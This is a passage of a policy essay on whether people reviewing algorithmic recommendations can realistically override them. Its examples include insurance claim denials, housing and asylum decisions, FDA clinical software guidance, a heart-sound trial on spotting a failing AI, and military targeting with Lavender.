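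The courts have not settled the matter. Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reported on 29 September that the case had survived a major challenge and that the company had been forced to turn over internal information. If those records show how often case managers asked for extra days before and after the target became stricter, they would be better evidence than anything now public.

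Approval rules can deter people from refusing a recommendation even without a numerical target. In 2023 an oncology nurse in California told the *Wall Street Journal* about an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She believed the alert was wrong, but she needed a doctor's approval to disregard it and said she risked discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required. Overriding the alert would have meant extra work and risk for the nurse, while the burden of complying fell on the patient. Requiring a second opinion can still be sensible when a missed infection might kill, but the requirement would deter the nurse less if a doctor were close at hand and the hospital did not punish her for asking.

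### Making refusal cheaper

Each of the usual remedies changes a different term in the model. One is to demand reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If accepting a recommendation also takes effort, *m*, the threshold becomes

(*b* + *k* − *m*) / (*a* + *b*).

The table starts from the earlier case in which the threshold was 0.92, and keeps *a* at 1 throughout.

| Arrangement | *b* | *k* | *m* | Threshold |
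|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons needed only for overriding, harsh treatment of wrong overrides | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Equal demands for reasons | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Protection for good-faith overrides | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both remedies | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Both remedies, plus a target that costs the reviewer 1 for every override | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

On these numbers, requiring reasons for accepting the tool's answer as well as for rejecting it achieves little, because fear of being wrong was most of what deterred staff. It also adds work to the 900 cases in which the tool is right, and staff may soon paste in the same sentence every time. A council could instead ask them to identify the document in the file that best supports the answer, which is harder to paste. The EDPS suggests that organisations might ask operators to explain why they reject an output, but that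 alone would recreate the Polish imbalance. Its better alternative is for operators to record their own decision before they see the system's, so that they do the same work whether or not they agree with it.

Protection for good-faith overrides needs a definition of good faith, or it will cover every officer or none. A workable definition might cover overrides made honestly, on evidence relevant to the legal test, and recorded at the time. It would not cover an officer who overrode the system to accept a friend, or who ignored a letter that plainly answered the question. The people who write appraisals also have to follow the definition, since a promise in the staff handbook gives officers little protection if a promotion panel sees only how often managers reversed an officer's overrides.

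The protection should not remove every consequence. If *b* and *k* were both zero, the threshold would be zero, and officers thinking only of the consequences for themselves would override at the slightest doubt. The council should treat wrong overrides and wrong acceptances alike, asking in both cases what the officer knew and why the process let the mistake through. The EDPS recommends this kind of inquiry after failures, rather than blaming the person operating the system.

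I would deal with targets first because, as the last row of the table shows, a penalty for every override completely cancels the other two remedies. Targets can have this effect without mentioning the tool. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used income records to claim money back from welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under policies and targets that rewarded the number issued. A housing officer with a daily quota faces a milder version of the same penalty whenever an override takes longer than an approval.

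A council still needs to know how often its officers override the tool, and it can collect those figures without tying anyone's pay or job to them. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would not be an improvement, because officers would reverse correct answers to meet it.

### Whether free overriding lets in bias

Polish policy-makers had a reason to distrust their staff. Critics of the earlier system said it allowed arbitrary choices, and people in similar positions received different help in different places. The American bail studies discussed earlier give this worry some support, since they found overrides that were inaccurate or racially uneven.

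Making refusal easy does harm when reviewers are overconfident. In the 60 earlier cases, the housing officer put the chance of a mistake at 0.7. If the true figure is 0.3, overriding all 60 would correct 18 decisions and spoil 42. With a threshold of 0.92, the officer would not override any of them.

But a high threshold for overriding the software is a poor safeguard against prejudice, because it mainly deters officers who are unsure, and a prejudiced officer may feel very certain. It can also lead officers to exercise judgement where nobody records it, as seems to have happened in the Polish interviews. Official permission to override can be biased too. The Polish training materials told staff that they could change a profile if they sensed a "discrepancy between the attitude represented by the unemployed" and the person's answers. That invites counsellors to act on suspicions about someone's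 character, when a better reason to override is a fact the software lacks.

Consistency is also worth less if the tool predicts the wrong thing. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) considers software that assigns jobseekers to programmes by their predicted risk of unemployment. The people at highest risk are not always those whom a programme would help most, so even a perfectly accurate prediction may not produce the best assignments. A caseworker might therefore make better assignments than the software, though this does not show that caseworkers do.

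A council can check for bias without making every override burdensome for the officer. Someone outside the officer's line of management could compare results for different groups, including cases where the officer accepted the tool's recommendation, because the tool may be biased too. An override in the applicant's favour might take effect at once, while one against the applicant would need a second officer to assess the file without seeing the first officer's answer. The extra check is there because wrongly refusing an applicant does more harm than wrongly accepting one. However, some people would then get flats because of facts that did not help others, and the council has too few flats.

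If the comparison shows that one officer's overrides are usually wrong in a certain type of case, the council can openly withdraw that officer's permission to override the tool in those cases. This is fairer to the other officers than putting a warning on everyone's screen. The council would then have to stop counting that officer's approval as a safeguard in those cases.

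## What a reviewer must know in order to disagree

An officer who can override the tool without personal disadvantage still has to recognise which recommendations are wrong. In the previous section's model, the officer acts on *p*, their own estimate of the chance of a mistake. Three kinds of information can change that estimate: facts about the case that do not come from the tool, the grounds for the recommendation, and knowledge of what the tool is for and which errors it tends to make. An officer may need all three, because each can reveal mistakes that the other two do not.

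### Three mistakes in the housing office

A man with epilepsy applies for housing. His doctor writes in a letter that medication controls his seizures, and the tool recommends "not vulnerable". At his interview, he mentions that he lost his tablets when his landlord threw him out and has had two seizures since. A reviewer could learn only from the interview that the recommendation is wrong, because the tool's reasoning from the letter was sound and its record with epilepsy may be excellent.

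A woman with depression has a borderline file, and the officer is inclined to accept the tool's assessment of "not vulnerable". If the screen showed the tool's grounds, the officer would see that it relied on a record of five trouble-free years in a council flat. The record belongs to someone else with the same name, and the woman has never had a council flat. Her letters and interview would not reveal the mistake, because nobody would think to ask her about a tenancy she never had.

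Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 applicants have a learning disability, which letters about physical illness seldom mention. The tool is wrong about 12 of these 30 and about 88 of the other 970, so its error rate is 40% for applicants with a learning disability and 9% for the rest. If ten officers share the work, each sees about three of the 30 applicants and one of the 12 mistakes. The reason the tool gives in such a case is true, because the file does record no relevant condition. The difference in error rates appears only when somebody combines all the officers' cases. An officer who has heard about it knows to ask how the applicant manages money and letters before accepting "not vulnerable".

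The pattern also tells the officer how seriously to take a disagreement. Suppose the tool is right with probability *t* and the officer with probability *o*, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the tool is the one at fault is

(1 − *t*)*o* / ((1 − *t*)*o* + *t*(1 − *o*)).

If an officer is right 80% of the time and a tool is right 90% of the time, the probability that the officer is right when they disagree is about 0.31. For applicants with a learning disability, for whom the tool is right only 60% of the time, it is about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the officer should accept the recommendation in an ordinary disagreement and override it for someone in this group. An officer who knew only the overall figure of 90% would accept the recommendation in both cases. In practice, the officer and the tool often read the same letters and make some of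 the same mistakes, which makes the more accurate of the two even more likely to be right when they disagree.

### The duty to make reasonable inquiries

English public law has long required officials to inform themselves before they decide. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), a newly elected council abandoned its predecessor's plan to replace selective grammar schools with comprehensives. The council then had little time to choose pupils for the coming school year, and teachers threatened not to help. The minister thought the council was behaving unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

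The House of Lords held that the order was unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that when AI materially influences a decision, the *Tameside* duty of reasonable inquiry should cover the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. A council with a conscientious reviewer is still subject to this duty, even though it falls outside the safeguards in Britain's new data protection rules. How much inquiry is enough depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system.

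In the housing office, the tool is suitable only if it answers the legal question. Suppose the supplier built it to predict who will need hospital treatment within six months. A man with a learning disability may be physically healthy and still cope with homelessness far worse than most people. An officer who adopts the tool's answer about him has decided whether he will need hospital treatment, which is not the question in the Housing Act. To judge the tool's reliability, the officer must know how often it is wrong and for whom, since a tool that makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases can still be wrong 40% of the time for one group.

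Huq uses later cases to set out the limits of this duty. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not just because another inquiry would have been sensible. This is the *Wednesbury* standard, English law's usual test of irrationality. In *Balajigari* (2019), an immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. That should help housing applicants, because officers have wide discretion in deciding who is "vulnerable".

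The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough. According to Huq, Craig's textbook *Administrative Law* (2025) argues that the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing test can be strict enough. If officials rely substantially on a recommendation, information about the system may become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

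Suppose the council tested its tool on 200 old files and found that it was wrong in 20, but never compared its results for disabled and other applicants. A careful council would have made that comparison, but under the ordinary standard a judge might still find that a reasonable council could have left it out. A judge who followed Craig would be more likely to call the test inadequate. Huq's argument is easier for a court to accept because it needs no new standard. But under it the council gets the benefit of the doubt, even though the council knows what tests it ran and the applicant usually doesn't.

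Courts may already expect more of decision-makers in some areas. In *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, Kumar-Banerjee (2026) interprets a recent ruling on immigration detention as giving the Home Secretary a more demanding duty of inquiry in certain cases than lawyers had thought. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain the source, relevance or quality of a system's key inputs.

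*Tameside* places the duty on the authority, so a council could in principle meet part of it without telling its officers anything. The head of housing might hold a full report on the tool's errors while the officer reading the file does not know the report exists. The report would help the council decide whether to keep the tool, but it would not help that officer decide whether to disagree with the tool's output on the file. Automation bias makes this worse because it can lead officers to stop making the inquiries the duty requires.

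### Summaries that stand in for the evidence

An officer can check a recommendation against the facts only if the officer has another source for those facts. Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses two tools that may leave officers without one. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises each applicant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions using the department's notes on conditions in other countries.

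*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a 2026 legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, objects that both tools write new text when they could have indexed the originals. Immigration law requires the official to consider every material fact, and a summary may leave one out. The opinion cites research suggesting that language models make less use of material in the middle of a long text, miss what a speaker implies, and do less well with cultures that English-language sources seldom describe. A man might mention halfway through a four-hour interview that the police had visited his brother, without explaining why that frightened him. If the summary omits the remark, the official has no reason to look for it.

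In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate. The department has not explained what it counted as inaccurate, so the figure could cover anything from a wrong date to an invented arrest. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, and some staff in the pilot said this was why the tool had saved them little time. The applicant does not see the summary before the decision.

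The Home Office maintains that the tools "do not, and cannot replace any part of the decision-making process". It designed the policy tool so that staff must open the full country document before deciding, and its evaluation found that the tools made decisions neither better nor worse. According to the opinion, however, staff can open a document without reading it. If officials read every transcript in full to check the summary, it is hard to see how the tool saves time, and if they don't, they are relying on the summary. This is a strong argument, though a summary could still save some time by showing an official what to look for when reading the full transcript.

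The opinion concludes that the Home Office has a "heightened" *Tameside* duty to examine the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions and their potential for bias. It adds that fairness requires the department to tell applicants about the tools and show them the output. These are lawyers' arguments for a campaigning client, based on what the government had published, not a court ruling.

Later documents make the concern about accuracy more serious. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the department introduced the summarising tool in April 2026 and that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked (22%) failed. The department has not published its marking form, so nobody outside can tell how serious the failures were or whether the figure is comparable with the pilot's 9%.

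References to the transcript would help an official catch statements that the software invented or distorted. They would do little about omissions, because a missing sentence has no reference to follow. The applicant is best placed to notice an omission, having been at the interview. Illingworth points out that applicants may already correct the record of the interview itself, so letting them correct the summary would only slightly extend an existing practice. A housing council could likewise send each applicant the one-paragraph medical summary to correct before an officer reads it.

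### The American rule on clinical software

Whether the US government regulates software that advises doctors depends partly on whether they can see the grounds for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. Three concern the software's inputs and its role as advice. The fourth requires that the software be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

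The US Food and Drug Administration gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on 29 January to replace a version three weeks old. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth criterion in other ways. The table lists what the guidance recommends that the software or its labelling provide to professionals.

| What the FDA recommends | Equivalent in the housing office |
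|---|---|
| The software's purpose, intended users and intended patients | Which question the tool answers, and for which applicants |
| The inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Which letters and records the tool reads, and whether it can read handwriting |
| How developers built and tested it, on what data and with what results | The tool's error rates, including for people with a learning disability |
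| Relevant facts about the patient, and any missing or corrupted data | The records behind this recommendation, and any letter the tool could not read |

The last row would have shown that the tenancy record was wrong, and the third would have alerted officers to learning disabilities. Nothing in the table would have revealed the lost epilepsy tablets. The FDA assumes that professionals will already know such facts, since it describes them as combining a recommendation with other information they have. That assumption is reasonable for a doctor with a patient in the room, but less so for an official who has only a summary.

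Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA also considers how far the software automates the task, and warns that automation bias grows when people must act urgently. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, this discussion of urgency and automation is new in 2026, and "time-critical" could describe much of health care.

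The guidance has become more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's comparison with the 2022 version, finds that the agency now permits such software more explicitly. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A doctor who receives one option instead of a list loses the most obvious prompt to compare, so information about the basis for the recommendation matters more.

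The rule depends on what the software is intended to make possible, which is a weakness because a developer can supply every item in the table to doctors who never read it. The guidance suggests testing how people use the software only "in some cases". The agency also does not review qualifying software as a device, so the doctor becomes one of the main checks on it. A doctor can read a summary of a validation study but cannot repeat the study, and would struggle to notice if the software had since become less accurate.

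### Heart-sound software that got worse

A randomised trial in *npj Digital Medicine* tested whether doctors would notice such a decline. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Participants first learned what data the system had been trained on and that it had been 96% accurate in testing. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different heartbeat, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

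Half the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this second procedure "cognitive forcing", and the researchers expected it to help people catch the AI's mistakes.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings, where the AI scored 90%, to 58% in the last ten. After the first ten, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it, so they rejected some of its mistakes but accepted too many others. Among participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer, unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, which suggests that the later recordings were not simply harder.

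Judging first did not help overall. In the last ten recordings, people who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Each of these recordings had only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one, so people who had already formed their own view ended up with the AI's answer nearly half the time.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes. Those who judged first became less confident in their own unaided answers, although those answers were no less accurate, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

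That was reasonable given what they had been told. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time. By the formula above, if the AI is 96% accurate, it is wrong in about 14% of disagreements. If its accuracy drops to 50%, it is wrong in 80% of them. The participants had the heart sound and a description of the AI's record, but the record was out of date, the AI gave no reasons for its answers, and the procedure did not include telling participants which answers had been right. An outdated error rate can therefore do more harm than none, because it gives the reviewer a good reason to trust a system that is no longer reliable.

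The trial has several limits. Eighteen of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience did not seem to affect the results. Participants could not examine patients or see other test results. The AI's decline was quick and always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to the results. The mismatched pictures also make it hard to say what caused the results in the last ten recordings. Real faults are often subtler, and doctors on a busy ward have more distractions than volunteers wearing headphones.

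### Child-welfare staff and wrong scores

An older study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), had more hopeful results. Maria De-Arteaga and co-authors examined the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Software showed them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault had caused it to miscalculate some scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

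The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Allegheny researchers asked whether people followed wrong scores less often than right ones. Participants in the heart-sound trial also rejected some wrong answers, which is why they did better than the AI once it began to fail. But the trial compared them with unaided judgement as well, and by that stricter standard they did badly. The Allegheny staff resisted wrong scores more often than right ones, but this does not show that they decided as well as they would have without a score.

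The information available to each group probably explains much of the remaining difference. Hotline staff had a caller's account of the child's situation and could look up the family's records. If the software miscalculated something from those records, the score might clash with what a worker had just read. In the trial, the people and the AI judged the same recording. Participants otherwise knew only the patient's age group and sex and where on the body the recording was made, so they had little to compare the AI's answer with.

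Experience may matter too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study stresses that the staff had the autonomy to consider additional information, and that overriding errors is more feasible for people trained and experienced in deciding without an automated system. Nearly half of the participants in the trial had no professional experience, and only a sixth had used digital recordings of heart sounds before. If experience without the tool is part of the explanation, the Allegheny result may not last, because a county that has used its software for fifteen years will employ many people who have never done the job without it.

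Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. A council could do so by letting some officers interview the applicant and giving others only the file, then comparing how many wrong recommendations each group accepts.

### Explanations, first judgements and questions

Designers have proposed several ways to help reviewers use what they know. The most common is to add explanations to the software's output. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues and the dermatology study showed that explanations or citations alone do not ensure that people choose well between their own answer and the software's.

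Explanations can also restore trust that reviewers were right to lose. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study of conversational AI in medical diagnosis, notes that well-designed explanations may partly make up for the trust a system loses through its errors. That is welcome if the errors were rare, but if the system has become unreliable, the explanation undoes a useful drop in trust.

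Useful explanations are probably those that a reviewer can check against something else. The woman with depression could immediately deny "Held a council tenancy from 2019 to 2024". "Low overall vulnerability based on housing history and health factors" sounds more thoughtful but gives the officer nothing to look up. For the man with epilepsy, even the best explanation would be accurate but useless, because the fact that mattered was never in the file.

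The heart-sound trial is the most direct recent evidence against relying on a judge-first procedure to keep reviewers from being swayed by the machine's answer, though it had only 24 people in each group. Reviewers may also defer too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. Someone who has just written down an answer may defend it, so the same procedure might produce too much deference in one office and too little in another.

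Judging first also leaves a record of what people thought before the machine influenced them. Suppose again that physicians are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently of the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they would initially disagree with it in 26% of cases. If its accuracy fell to 50%, they would disagree in 50% of cases, and if it were always wrong, in 80%. Almost none of the participants noticed the decline for themselves, but anyone who plotted their first answers against the AI's would have seen it. A hospital or council could therefore use first judgements to monitor the system even if they did not improve any decisions. Schlicker and colleagues add that making people judge for themselves may help to preserve their skills, though it takes more time per case.

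A less familiar proposal is software that questions the reviewer, which the cognitive scientist Pim Haselager and colleagues call a "reflection machine". It asks the reviewer to defend a decision rather than offering a second recommendation. For example, it might point out a fact in the file that seems to count against the decision. Designers have tested this idea much less than explanations or first judgements, and it is largely unknown whether such questions make reviewers catch more errors in ordinary work.

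If the software questioned officers only when they disagreed with the tool, it would repeat the mistake of the Polish job centres, where staff had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one. A question can also steer people as effectively as a recommendation. For example, "Have you considered that his seizures are under control?" gives an officer a reason to refuse the man with epilepsy.

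Good questions would make the officer look for information the tool doesn't have. For a file with no recorded condition, the software might ask whether anyone has checked for a learning disability, since the council knows that the tool often misses it. For any file, it might ask what the applicant said at interview that isn't in the letters. An officer who had no time to hold an interview could not answer, so the council would at least learn that there had been no interview before it sent the refusal.

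## Time, workload and a workable alternative

An officer may be unable in practice to refuse an AI tool's recommendation, even if the council permits refusal, protects the officer from blame and supplies good information about the tool. The officer may have no time to open the file, no alternative to offer the applicant, or too little practice at deciding without the tool.

If reading a file takes 8 minutes, an officer who does nothing else in a seven-hour day can read 52 files. If the council expects that officer to approve 210 recommendations a day, at least 158 of them, just over three in four, will go out unread. The tool is wrong in one case in ten, so about 21 of the 210 are mistakes, and an officer who picks files at random will open about five of those.

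Refusing takes time too. If one file in ten needs a fresh 40-minute assessment, the average file takes 12 minutes. The officer then reads only 35 files, and five in six go out unread. So an officer who finds and corrects mistakes reads fewer files than one who finds none.

The officer could instead spend two minutes on every file, but would read only about a quarter of each. Choosing which files to open would work better. If two-thirds of the 21 mistakes were among the 52 cases closest to the tool's cut-off, an officer who could see the scores would open 14 of the mistaken cases. The other 158 applicants would still have had no review, although the ICO's draft guidance requires one for each of them. To read everything, the council needs four officers, or six if they also carry out the fresh assessments.

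### Denials signed in batches

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review the claim first. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, carried out these reviews. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches.

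Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Cigna disputes the average, but according to a company spreadsheet, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A doctor who worked on nothing else for seven hours a day over 40 days would have had just over eight seconds per claim. If the spreadsheet is accurate, the medical director cannot have read the patients' records.

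The shortage of time was part of the design. An ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the denials saved money only if nobody spent long on them. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told the reporters that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

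Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. In its answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They added that the review could be efficient because the doctors relied on coverage policies that Cigna had already developed from the scientific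 literature.

According to the patients' complaint, their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

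The judge was ruling on the patients' allegations, before any evidence about what the doctors did. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Some of the patients can still argue that Cigna breached its duties in running the plans. The parties would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, under the timetable they proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

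State legislators have moved faster. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) counts four states that passed laws in 2025 against using AI to deny claims on medical grounds, and Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven more. Under the text from the Arizona Legislature, a medical director must review each such denial individually and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law took effect on 1 July 2026, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that Washington's law also requires reviewers to evaluate each patient's clinical history and circumstances.

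Arizona's provision on claims sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, so an insurer might try to satisfy it with an eight-second review. But it requires a review before the insurer denies a claim. An insurer with too few doctors to review a claim therefore cannot lawfully deny it, and must pay it or leave it undecided. The rule also applies only to denials, which lets doctors spend their time on the decisions that can hurt patients. Under a similar rule, if only 50 of the housing officer's 210 daily recommendations were refusals, the officer could read all 50 in 400 minutes.

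### Two kinds of time pressure in war

An insurer that needs more time can hire more doctors, but a government cannot delay an incoming missile. Amoroso and colleagues call the government's shortage of time inherent. They call a shortage induced when superiors create it by expecting people to keep pace with a machine.

Their example of an inherent scarcity of time is nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between a missile's launch and its impact. Supporters of AI in warning systems argue that faster detection would give leaders more of that time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders must also check whether the warning is true. Even a system with an excellent record can be wrong, it may make mistakes that no human observer would make, and its reasoning may be hard to inspect. If the software saved four minutes but the check took five, leaders would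 have one minute less to think. Nobody has published such timings for a real warning system, so the reply shows only that the gain is uncertain.

Amoroso and colleagues use the phrase "extended meaningful human control" for applying the demand for control to decision support as well as autonomous weapons. They start from a 2021 position paper by the ICRC, which wanted people to be able to assess whether an autonomous weapon is confined to lawful targets, and to intervene if necessary. With decision support the main danger is that the software distorts the commander's picture of the situation. They therefore require that people be able to do four things:

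- assess whether what the system reports having detected is true;
- form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendation;
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on it;
- filter the system's information and advice.

If software labels a house as a command post because of an aerial on the roof, an officer needs time to find out whether the aerial exists, whether it supports the conclusion, and who would die in a strike. Amoroso and colleagues propose interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, training that encourages scepticism, and a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command. The last seems most relevant to induced scarcity, because an analyst can't change a quota that a general has set.

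### Lavender and the twenty seconds

In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The report relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, the system listed up to 37,000 people and was thought to be right about 90% of the time.

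According to a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

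That check could catch very few mistakes. If 10% of the names on a list of 37,000 are wrong, 3,700 people are on it by mistake, and every man among them would pass the check.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,260 names in a seven-hour day and finish the whole list in about a month. At an hour each, the same list would take 100 analysts about 53 days. An hour may well be too little for a decision to kill someone, and the army did not necessarily attack everyone listed. Still, the calculation suggests that commanders mostly created the shortage themselves, since they could have assigned more analysts, shortened the list or attacked more slowly. In an earlier +972 report on a system that proposed buildings as well as people, an officer said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

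The Israeli military rejects this account. In a response quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. In both, software gathered the data, and the question is what analysis people did after its initial analysis. Officers could have skipped an examination that the army required. But the two sides seem to disagree about the rule too, because the officers said they had permission to adopt the lists without a thorough check. Neither account settles what happened in a particular strike, since one relies on anonymous sources and the other on the army's own word.

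If the officers are right, people still made the decision when they used the software. Commanders had a great deal of control because they chose to adopt the lists and set the pace of approval, but the 20 seconds they allowed left the analyst with little control.

American forces also want to move faster. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy sought "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", and its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. At a hearing of a congressional human rights commission in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time, and said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate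 the control". Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce very different outputs, so a commander's experience with a system in one operation may not show how it will behave in the next.

### What delay costs

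The best argument for speed is that delay also kills people. If a rocket crew is about to fire on a town, spending an hour confirming the crew's position may lead to more deaths than a mistake would.

A simple model shows when a check is worth the delay. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *L* the number of lives lost by acting on a wrong one, and *q* the chance that the check would catch the mistake. Let *d* be the expected number of lives lost for each minute of delay, and *t* the length of the check in minutes. The check saves more lives than it costs if

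*pqL* > *dt*.

Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, a wrong strike kills two people, and the check catches half of the mistakes. The left side is then 0.1. If rockets are about to launch and each minute of delay leads to 0.5 deaths on average, the check is worth making only if it takes less than 12 seconds. At 0.01 deaths a minute, it can take up to ten minutes. For a suspect asleep at home who threatens nobody that night, *d* is close to zero and the officer could spend hours on the check.

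The model treats all deaths alike, but the law of war does not. An army may not attack someone without good reason to think they are a lawful target, even if the expected death totals favour attacking. Within that limit, the model shows that the case for speed depends on the kind of operation. Commanders who argue for speed should be able to say what harm a minute's delay would do in that operation, not just that they are at war.

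Software can also save time without forcing anyone to hurry. If it cuts the time needed to prepare a target from three hours to ten minutes, an analyst could spend an hour checking the result and still finish in less than half the original time. Analysts come under pressure again when commanders use all the time saved to produce more targets.

Sometimes the pressure is real and the software does detect something that people missed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance focused on his compound. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing images and video, detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a man named Barakat,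 says the vehicle was carrying him and two other farm workers home from an olive press. The other two died, and he lost an arm.

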